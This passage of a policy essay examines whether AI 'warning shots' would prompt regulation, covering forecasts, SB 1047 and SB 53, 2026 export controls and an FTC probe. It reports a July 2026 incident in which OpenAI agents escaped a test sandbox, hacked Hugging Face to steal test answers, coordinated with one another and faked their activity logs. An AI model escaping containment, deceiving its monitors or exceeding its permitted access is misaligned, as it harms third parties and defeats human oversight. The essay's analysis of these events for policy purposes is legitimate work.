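Soares posted the essay on LessWrong (So8res, 2022), where Daniel Kokotajlo replied that this was only one case, and that governments sometimes fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. Another commenter gave the slow spread of nuclear weapons as an example, since many more states had reasons to want a bomb than to want gain-of-function research. A third answered that both superpowers had wanted to stop the spread and had the leverage to do it. A fourth recalled research by Anders Sandberg finding that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. AI would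 be among the hardest things to ban by that rule.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum listed stronger government responses, including those to the September 11 attacks, the Y2K computer bug and the risk of asteroid strikes. Rob Bensinger defended Soares by arguing that matching these responses would not be enough. If controlling advanced AI is harder than anything governments have managed before, they would have to do better than they ever have. This defense depends on how hard controlling AI is, so someone who thinks it is easier can accept everything Soares wrote about COVID and remain hopeful.

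Soares's test case has since changed a little. In *Caring, the problem within*, the virologist Wain-Hobson credits an executive order by President Trump with restricting dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States after 13 years of argument. Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia had not followed. "Approximately nothing" is no longer accurate for the United States, but the long delay and the lack of international coordination are about what Soares would have predicted.

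COVID was also a weak warning about laboratory research. Everyone knew about the pandemic, and it did immense harm, but nobody has established that a laboratory caused it. The If Anyone Builds It website argues that even a small chance of a laboratory origin justified a ban. That may be right, but how governments actually responded mostly suggests that r is low after a weak warning, as the surface-area argument for SB 1047 assumes.

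Other replies put less weight on governments. The researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah both hoped that a warning would change what AI companies do. Thomas Larsen, who had a similar hope, estimated a less than 10% chance of a warning shot, an 80% chance that one would move substantial resources into safety, and a 70% chance that this would be enough. The chance of all three is therefore less than 5.6%.

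Eli Lifland estimated a 75% chance of at least one warning, a 50% chance that safety advocates would have a good plan ready, a 35% chance that they could get it carried out, and a 5% chance that doing so would turn a doomed future into a good one. The product is about 0.66%, which Lifland considered high for a contribution to reducing AI risk.

The two estimates aren't fully comparable. Lifland counted events that scare people about AI even if they don't resemble the danger safety researchers fear most, which may explain part of the gap between 75% and 10%. Lifland's 5% also covers only futures that would go well because of the warning, while Larsen's 70% includes some that would have gone well anyway, so it overstates how much the warning helps.

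### Hard cases

The table applies the five questions to events that are difficult to place.

| Event | Public? | Harm | Traced to AI? | Agreement on meaning | Larger danger? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, found months later to be AI-assisted | Yes | Large | Late | Partial | Yes | Weak warning |
| Pandemic of disputed origin | Yes | Extreme | Perhaps never | Little | Only if traced | Weak warning or none |
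| Slow job loss | Gradually | Large | In part | Little | Mostly a different one | Usually not a warning shot |
| Model caught copying itself | If the company discloses it | None | At once | Partial | Yes | Near miss, weak warning if public |

Public attention to a cyberattack depends more on how much it disrupts daily life than on the attackers' technical skill. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* compares two attacks that did not involve AI agents. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, and few people outside the security field remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline reached only the billing systems, but the company stopped pumping fuel, and drivers in the southeastern United States queued for gasoline.

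AI's role is harder to see. A skilled gang could produce a better phishing email or a larger network of hijacked computers without AI. After a cyberattack disrupted Minnesota water utilities in July 2026, it was unclear for some time whether AI had played any part. Investigators of the Mexican breach could detect AI's role more easily because the code changed faster than people could have written it.

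As AI becomes a standard tool for hackers, evidence that they used it will become less informative. Investigators will learn more by asking whether the hackers could have done the same damage without it. If investigators could answer that for an attack on a water supply before service was restored, the attack might count as a clear warning.

A pandemic would do far more harm but might be a weaker warning. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million excess deaths, and experts still disagree about its origin. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* reports that mainstream scientific opinion favors a natural origin, while several US agencies, including the CIA, lean toward a laboratory leak with low or moderate confidence. Proving that someone had made a virus with AI's help would be even harder. The virus might show no trace of AI's involvement. The AI company might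 have deleted the relevant conversations or prefer to hide them, and a careful attacker would have spread the work over several accounts and models.

Meanwhile, scientists would be using AI to develop vaccines, which would make the technology more popular. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* adds that a severe pandemic could keep governments too busy to regulate AI while hardly slowing AI development.

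Job loss is visible to everyone, but there is no single moment when people notice it. Leicht expects slightly fewer openings for each new group of graduates rather than deserted villages. The OECD's AI incident monitor classes an event as an incident if AI has caused harm and as a hazard if it plausibly could. In the OECD's *Economists and Tech Leaders Warn of AI-Driven Economic Disruption and Job Losses* (2026), the monitor classed a July warning about mass unemployment as a hazard because the harm had not yet happened.

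Once job losses are large enough to alarm legislators, it will be too late for a law meant to prevent them. Unions and employers would also dominate the debate, and they would be concerned about wages, not loss of control over AI. Someone who thinks the main danger is that people lose their economic power would classify the same losses differently, and might see a sudden wave of layoffs as a clear warning.

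### Forecasts

Published forecasts cover parts of the classification but do not give probabilities for the three scenarios. The most useful come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The survey asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median AI expert said 62%, the median superforecaster (a generalist with a strong record of predictions) said 70%, and members of the public said 35%.

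If such an event occurs, the experts saw a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives an overall probability of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

These figures measure harm, but a harmful event is a clear warning only if AI's role in it is also clear. Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as the causes, and AI's role in either may be hard to establish. If half of the harmful events were clear warnings, which is only a guess, the chance of a clear warning would be 8% by 2031 and 31% by 2050. The 30% used in the previous section's invented example may be reasonable for someone who expects dangerous AI around 2050, but it is much too high for someone who expects it by 2031.

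MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked another group of experts how severe the harm from various AI risks would be, and their answers were far more pessimistic. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that they gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. They put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in AI models if companies and governments carry on as they are.

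"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. Oddly, one type of risk was given a higher chance of causing this than the first panel gave to any event with 50 deaths by 2031. The intangible harms may explain some of the gap, but it is a reason not to rely on either number alone.

Bettors on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, have estimated the chances of several kinds of warning. In July 2025, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* showed a 34% chance of an incident that large by the end of 2026 and 71% by the end of 2030, with each death counted as $10 million in losses. In May 2026, *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* showed a 25% chance of one costing over $100 million that year, though few people had bet on it. In December 2025, *Will there be a warning shot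 before October 20, 2026?* showed an 18% chance that a single event would make several major AI companies sharply shift their efforts toward alignment. That figure depends on the companies' response as well as the event, so it cannot serve as an estimate of how likely a warning is.

People also disagree about whether a loss of control would give any warning. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security*. According to its foreword, the practitioners could not agree on whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered.

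The median expert on the panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. That is about three times the chance they gave to a major harmful event by 2031, so they apparently expected officials to act before any such event. Blocking one release is easier than passing a law, but the forecast suggests that r may not be very low even after a weak warning.

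## What a law gives a government before a crisis

The surface-area argument for SB 1047 depends on an early law being useful before a disaster gets legislators' attention. Its usefulness depends on what it sets up. A government's surface area includes only the staff, information channels, definitions and powers that officials can already use without new legislation. It excludes draft bills and agencies that have a budget but no staff.

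Surface area has eight main parts. The table shows the scenario in which each part helps most, compared with what would have happened without it. These are judgments based on how each part works, since nobody has measured the effects.

| Part | How it works | Adds most with | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials whose job is to watch | They read companies' reports, compare them and alert decision-makers | A weak warning | Someone has to connect small or disputed events. After a clear warning everyone is watching, and with none there is less to read. |
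| Information they receive | Companies hand over safety plans, test results and incident reports | A weak warning | Small incidents may be visible only in reports. Plans and test results are also of some use when no incident occurs. |
| Whistleblower channels | Employees can report hidden dangers or false statements without losing their jobs | No warning | Employees may know of a danger that has not yet caused any visible event. |
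| Legal definitions | They settle which companies have duties and which events count as incidents | A clear warning | Legislators in a hurry can reuse terms that companies and courts already understand. |
| Power to investigate | Officials can demand records and question staff | A weak warning | They may establish AI's role while the public still cares. After a clear warning, people already know it. |
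| Power to update rules | An agency can change thresholds or requirements without a new statute | A weak warning | Legislators probably won't act, but the agency has some evidence to justify a change. |
| Liability | Courts make careless companies pay | A clear warning | A plaintiff needs a serious harm and proof that AI caused it. |
| Power to order a halt | Officials can stop a company from releasing or running a model | A clear warning | Officials have grounds that a court will accept, and days matter while the danger continues. |

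If this is roughly right, the two SB 1047 commenters were each correct about different parts of the bill. The parts that help officials notice a problem generally make more difference when warnings are weak or absent, while liability and halt orders make more difference after a clear warning.

Some parts of a law that help most after a weak warning are still valuable after a clear one, because nobody can create them quickly. A legislature can found an agency in a month, but the agency would not have two years of old incident reports to compare with the new ones. This is a reason to set h, the value of having the law early, above zero in the earlier formula.

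The parts also depend on one another. An incident report is useless until somebody reads it, and an official who spots a danger needs some power to act on it. A law with half the parts may therefore be much less than half as useful as a law with all of them. After AI agents escaped containment in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, considered companies' voluntary reports insufficient. Arnold wanted several parts in place together before the next major incident: mandatory incident reporting, power to investigate, more visibility into the models companies use internally, and a defined government response.

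### Rules that produce evidence

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree to collect more information about it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a government can make this impossible by demanding strong evidence before it regulates at all. As examples, they cite Newsom's veto of SB 1047, in which he called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and a 2024 article by seventeen researchers who wanted risks to meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies.

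Their argument starts from the fact that companies know most about their own models and choose what to publish. After the Sydney chatbot threatened users, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind it. If a government waits for strong public evidence before requiring disclosure, companies can keep that evidence weak by publishing little.

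Some of the evidence may never exist. Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because the other side in a lawsuit can use an engineer's worried email against them. They cite Grimshaw v. Ford (1981) as a precedent for companies losing in court over their own internal messages. This advice gives AI companies a reason not to write their concerns down unless a law requires it.

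A long run of successes is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and this record made it easier for engineers to neglect safety warnings.

The paper separates rules about what developers may do (substantive regulation) from rules about how they do it (process regulation). In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. Uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban, which may be a serious mistake, but to require a label sooner. The distinction also matters for thresholds based on computing power or cost, which are poor measures of danger. A threshold that is too low does less harm when it triggers registration, because some companies fill in unnecessary forms, than when it triggers a ban, because people lose useful products.

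Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including government AI institutes, registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, shutdown plans, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. They found that by February 2025 the European Union had adopted nine in full and five in part. The United States had adopted one, its AI Safety Institute, and had two partial proposals. SB 53 and the other state laws have since filled some of the gaps.

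The argument is convincing for facts that companies already have or can cheaply record, but less so for facts that nobody knows how to establish. No test is yet good enough to show that a capable model is safe, and requiring companies to file the results of poor tests might falsely reassure officials.

One objection to the 15 measures is that they would burden companies too much. The paper replies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to take the most demanding ones. Those promises reduce the burden the measures would add, but also the benefit. The remaining benefit is protection against companies breaking their promises, and coverage of companies that never made any.

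Another objection is that the information could lead to stricter regulation or to lawsuits. The paper accepts this, but says it would happen only if the information persuaded people. That is a good reply if officials read the evidence fairly. The evidence might also persuade them to regulate less, if two years of reports contained nothing serious.

### Vague documents

A company can obey a disclosure rule and still disclose very little. The commenter in *What is SB 1047 for?* who defended the bill as emergency preparedness cited the voluntary policies of 2024 as examples. Anthropic's policy mostly let its leadership decide whether a risk was too high and whether the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's policy was clearer about which abilities the company would consider risky, but gave its leadership nearly unlimited freedom to judge the safeguards. Competition encourages this vagueness, because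 a company that has promised specific tests cannot easily skip them when a rival is about to overtake it.

Under one of the 15 measures, courts would compare a defendant's safety documents with those of other developers, so that a vague plan would look bad beside a specific one. None of the seven jurisdictions in the paper had such a rule. The rule would fail if every company wrote equally vague plans, and it would have no direct effect until somebody sued. Fixing a vague plan before a disaster requires an official who can read a 50-page plan, see what is missing and ask for it.

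Agencies may struggle to hire such people, because AI companies pay much more. Publishing company policies partly makes up for this, because people outside government can read them too. The commenter knew of independent analysts who already did so closely, and thought that SB 1047's board could at least give them an audience in government. Members of Congress had also written to AI companies asking for details of their security and whistleblower procedures. Shutdown plans seemed especially useful to the commenter, because officials could ask in advance when a full shutdown would be necessary and how anyone would check that it had happened.

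### Captured agencies and stretched remits

A skilled agency may still serve the companies it oversees, which political scientists call capture. Capture could do the most damage after a weak warning. When experts disagree about an incident, legislators may rely on the agency to interpret it, and officials who hope to work for an AI company later may call it harmless. Legislators would then be more confident that nothing was wrong than if they had no agency. In the earlier invented example, Policy A's staffed agency removed 4 points of risk after a weak warning, but a captured one might remove none or even add some.

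The LessWrong commenter who doubted that officials would stay honest suggested choosing board members by proportional election or by lot. The candidates would be a mix of people who worry about AI, engineers who understand it, and judges and others with experience of conflicts of interest. A whistleblower channel is another check, if it leads outside the captured agency. The defender of emergency preparedness thought the channel itself mattered more than legal protection for its users. Even employees who can't be fired need a way to reach someone who understands their report.

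Some opponents of SB 1047 feared the opposite, that officials would do too much. They imagined a governor who sees an image on X, calls it misinformation and a threat to democracy, and tells the attorney general to shut down the chatbot Grok. Supporters answered that no court would accept this, since the image would fall far short of a "critical harm". The opponents replied that officials could get much of what they wanted through informal guidance, which companies might follow to stay out of trouble.

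Narrow definitions let courts block abuses of power, but they protect less well against informal pressure. They are also a drawback in the weak-warning scenario, where the first sign of danger may be something nobody thought to include. Letting an agency update the rules is a compromise, because it can add new kinds of incident as they appear. But US agencies normally have to publish a draft rule and consider public comments first. Exempting AI regulators from these procedures would let them keep up with the technology, but it would also remove a check on the officials the opponents feared.

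### The export controls of June 2026

Most of these objections concern laws written for AI. In June 2026, the US government ordered a halt without such a law. Before the halt, on June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. According to an analysis in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have required licenses without an existing statute that allowed it or a new one from Congress.

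Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its power to control exports. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and giving a foreigner access inside the United States can count as a "deemed export". According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*, the department's directive came at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred every foreign national from the two models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to enforce this, so it turned both models off for everyone.

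Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. His post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), refers to an evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would reach the wrong people.

Officials acted much faster than any legislature could have, and they did so before any disaster, out of concern about what the models could do. But the order suited the problem poorly. If the models were dangerous because they helped hackers, a company able to check users' nationality could have obeyed the order and kept serving American hackers. The order also left Anthropic's American employees free to use the models internally. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, advises companies to consider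 whether they need to check the nationality of AI users. Such checks could be expensive and would not make a model safer.

The order also influenced companies that had not received it. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad release on July 8. In early August, it reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

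Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single one does. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) came to a similar view, even though the Center is on the left and the Foundation is friendlier to the administration's goals. The essay's author had predicted when Trump signed the order that the voluntary program would become compulsory in practice.

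Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials halted Mythos because they saw a real danger or because they wanted to punish a company they disliked. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and wanted to label the company a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress accepts that the halt may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. The secrecy also makes the halt less useful as a warning, because legislators and other developers learn less about the danger when the government doesn't explain why it stopped the model.

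### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, improvised a different part of surface area, the power to investigate. It opened a probe of OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On October 14 it sent each company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for gathering evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026).

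On October 26 the FTC widened the probe by demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too. Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors the same day (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the probe could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

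A government can use a general consumer law to put pressure on an AI company and obtain documents that no voluntary report would contain. But the law limits the FTC to practices that are unfair or deceptive to consumers, and several of the incidents behind the probe involved unreleased models that hacked websites. Because those models had no customers to deceive, the FTC may have to argue that the companies misled the public about their safeguards, which could be why it asked for marketing materials.

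Such investigations can also be slow. In September, Claims Journal (2025) reported that the FTC had been examining since 2023 whether ChatGPT violated consumer protection laws. A two-year investigation may be good enough to punish a company after a clear disaster, but after a weak warning, the public would lose interest long before the FTC could say what had happened.

An AI-specific law that required companies to publish safety plans would make the FTC's job easier. If a company ignored its plan, investigators could compare its conduct with what it had published. This would work only if the plan were specific, since it is hard to catch a company breaking a vague promise.

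### Whether existing powers are enough

In these cases, officials used existing powers to stop two leading models in an evening and to demand testimony from executives. Someone could conclude that AI-specific law is unnecessary. At the least, powers like these belong in the baseline against which a new law is judged. A new statute that lets officials halt a model adds only what export controls cannot already do, which is less than a supporter might have assumed before June 2026.

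But existing powers do not supply all eight parts. Export controls and consumer law help officials who already suspect a problem, but neither requires companies to report a dangerous test result or an escaped agent. The administration tried to fill this gap in October, when its AI task force announced that all AI companies must immediately notify the government of incidents. However, a reporting duty that depends on an announcement is easier to drop than one in a statute. The parts that are hardest to improvise are therefore mostly the ones that help most when warnings are weak or absent.

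Old statutes may also be too weak for some models. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave federal agencies little room to regulate open-weight models, which anyone can download. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, which would limit a new law too. A halt order therefore has to come before publication, when the company's own tests may be the only evidence officials have.

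The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models that companies still control, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It describes the recently introduced Frontier Act and AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts. Anthropic asked for something similar after the June order. In a statement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

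Critics of licensing would object to a statutory version too. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, which might start with safety and end with control over what models say. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that licensing tends to become a barrier that protects established companies from new ones.

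The first objection applies more strongly to the improvised system, where a company has no published rule that it can ask a court to enforce. The second is a valid objection to requiring approval for every release, with or without a statute. It is much weaker against a power that officials use only in emergencies, and very weak against requiring only the largest developers to report incidents.

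## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 as a test

California's SB 53 had been in force for half a year when AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and hacked another company. A state official concluded that the attack fell below the law's threshold for a mandatory report. The case lets readers compare what the two SB 1047 commenters expected with what people did after a real warning.

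### What happened

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the attack had come from its own models. It had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that nobody appears to have told them to do so.

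KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes an attack involving more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

In late August, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the incident. It reported that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, 700 had joined the attack, and agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, but it let the investigators study only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

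By the five tests, the incident was a weak warning, because it injured nobody and caused what Arnold and Llerena describe as limited financial harm. It did well on some of the tests. The public heard about it quickly, Hugging Face knew from the start that the attacker was an AI agent, and the agents pursued a narrow goal by means their developer had tried to rule out, which points to a larger danger.

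People also drew different lessons from the incident. Three state lawmakers called it a warning shot. A Google DeepMind employee called the summer's breakouts a wake-up call to harden training environments, which is a lesson more for engineers than for legislators. A Business Insider journalist gave the cynical reading that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

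The incident was still much closer to a clear warning than most weak warnings are likely to be. Other OpenAI agents had flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May and breached an Australian government health portal in June. Both incidents came to light later than the Hugging Face attack did. Governments probably respond more to a case like July's than to a typical weak warning.

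### Why California did not require a report

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, but only California's law was in force in July. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law as enacted, lists the definition's four categories. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine what it does.

| Category | What has to happen | The July incident |
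|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury | No injury |
| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Harm far too small |
| Loss of control | A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | Control arguably lost, but no injury |
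| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, under further conditions | Disputed |

The catastrophe category covers conduct that includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control. That fairly describes the July incident, which fell short only in the scale of the harm. The incident also fell outside the loss-of-control category because that category requires death or injury, a condition legislators added in late amendments, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Without that condition, OpenAI would have had a hard time arguing that it had nothing to report.

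The deception category requires no injury. It has four elements, and all of them must be present:

1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked activity logs make this element much easier to establish.
2. It did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents got around their isolation from the internet, and a false log makes monitoring harder, so this is probably true as well.
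3. It did so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".
4. The manner in which it did so demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Accounts of the third element differ. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local says the whole reporting duty covers only incidents outside an evaluation. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion may not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on a set task in a closed environment. As far as they knew, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company.

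The statute's wording supports Arnold and Llerena's reading. The exclusion appears only in the deception category, and "this behavior" most naturally refers to a model deceiving its developer, which a hacking test is not designed to elicit. On the broader reading, a company could avoid reporting almost any deception that occurred during testing, when developers are most likely to see it.

The fourth element is the hardest to satisfy. An attack that cost one company a limited amount is far less than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. One could answer that the agents showed they could hack without human supervision, an ability the law itself lists as a route to catastrophe. But the developer makes the first judgment, and it has an interest in finding that the risk has not increased. Arnold and Llerena object that officials need reports to find out whether an incident signals greater risk, so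 the law should not make reporting depend on the answer.

SB 53 also may not have covered the unreleased model. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and public data do not show whether this one exceeded that threshold, according to recommendations published with LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

Companies send their reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR and Redwood published their findings about the faked logs only later that month, so the case for the deception category may have looked weaker at the hearing than it does now.

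A mandatory report under SB 53 would have needed to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualified, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the public gets only a yearly anonymized summary, starting in 2027. The public therefore learned more from OpenAI's voluntary announcement than it would have through SB 53, even if the law had covered the incident.

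### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

Senator Wiener told Mission Local in September that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The bill's text mostly supports this. As summarized by Inside Global Tech, the bill defined an AI safety incident as one that demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm in any of four ways. The definition did not require injury or deception. Two of the four ways fit the July incident well: a model autonomously doing something no user requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The other two were theft or escape of a model's weights and unauthorized use of a model to cause critical harm.

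Wiener is probably right about the duty to report, but OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed it. SB 1047 used the words "demonstrably increases", so someone who doubts that the July attack showed a higher risk of catastrophe could raise the same objection under that bill, although it did not require the increase to be material. The bill's thresholds for computing and cost might also have excluded the unreleased model.

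SB 1047 would also have given the company less time to report. *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, calls the bill's 72-hour deadline aggressive.

It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the attack. The best argument that it would have rests on the irregular activity OpenAI noticed in May. If that activity amounted to a critical failure of controls, OpenAI would have had to report it weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, and officials could have started asking questions. But OpenAI would first have had to recognize the activity as such a failure.

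The yearly independent audits, which the bill required from January 1, 2026, according to LegiPlex, might also have helped. Nathan Calvin, who had worked to pass the bill, told Mission Local that mandatory audits could have helped prevent incidents of this kind. An auditor might have found the weakness in the sandbox. However, the audits were meant to check whether a company complied with the law, not to examine every piece of its software, and some companies might not have finished their first one by July.

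### The European reporting duty

OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office of the European Commission. The EU AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to that office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI's report alone does not show that European law worked where California's did not.

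LawAI argues that this gives the European law too much credit. The act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the July incident, and "property" in this part of the act seems to mean physical objects. The definition fits poorly because lawmakers wrote it for AI systems with a specific purpose and reused it when they added rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT.

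The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, also requires a report if a model's involvement led to such a breach, but neither document binds a court.

Another complication is that the act mainly applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the model that did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, went on sale on July 9, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. Its involvement probably brought the incident within the act, which might not have covered an attack by unreleased models alone.

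OpenAI could therefore have reasonably argued for staying silent in Europe too. It did not report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported the Australian breach.

Still, the European regulator has one advantage. It could announce that it would interpret an outdated definition to include cyberattacks, and companies that want its goodwill have a reason to accept that interpretation. California's Office of Emergency Services has no power to add a category of incident, though LawAI recommends giving it that power.

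### The responses

Congress reacted first, with a bill. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems. It would also let the secretary of homeland security, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, order a slowdown or shutdown of a system able to cause catastrophic harm.

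Much of the bill was probably written before the news broke, because two days is very little time to draft a federal bill and find a sponsor from the other party. The shutdown power would have done little in July, because the government would have had to know that the agents were loose, and Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by the time OpenAI worked out where it came from.

On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had not supported until after Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could bypass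 another company's security controls and compromise that company's confidential information.

That definition fits the Hugging Face attack closely, but it may be too narrow. The day before OpenAI explained the attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. An escape like that might not count, because no confidential information was at stake. LawAI proposes a broader list that includes any theft of unreleased weights, any case of a model circumventing its developer's controls, and any autonomous cyberattack, whether or not harm results. A company can observe all of these events, so it would not first have to decide whether catastrophe had become more likely.

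OpenAI's request also came in the last days of California's legislative session, and SB 53 went unamended.

On September 4, Wiener and the lawmakers behind the New York and Illinois laws, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, asked AI companies to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with outside parties to verify it. They said in a statement, quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. This suggests that even these legislators doubted a stronger law would come soon.

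Newsom responded on September 18 with *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026). The order cited agents that had defeated their companies' security and hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. It gave a state agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the law, including a "kill switch" for frontier models and a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would cover the recent cases. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

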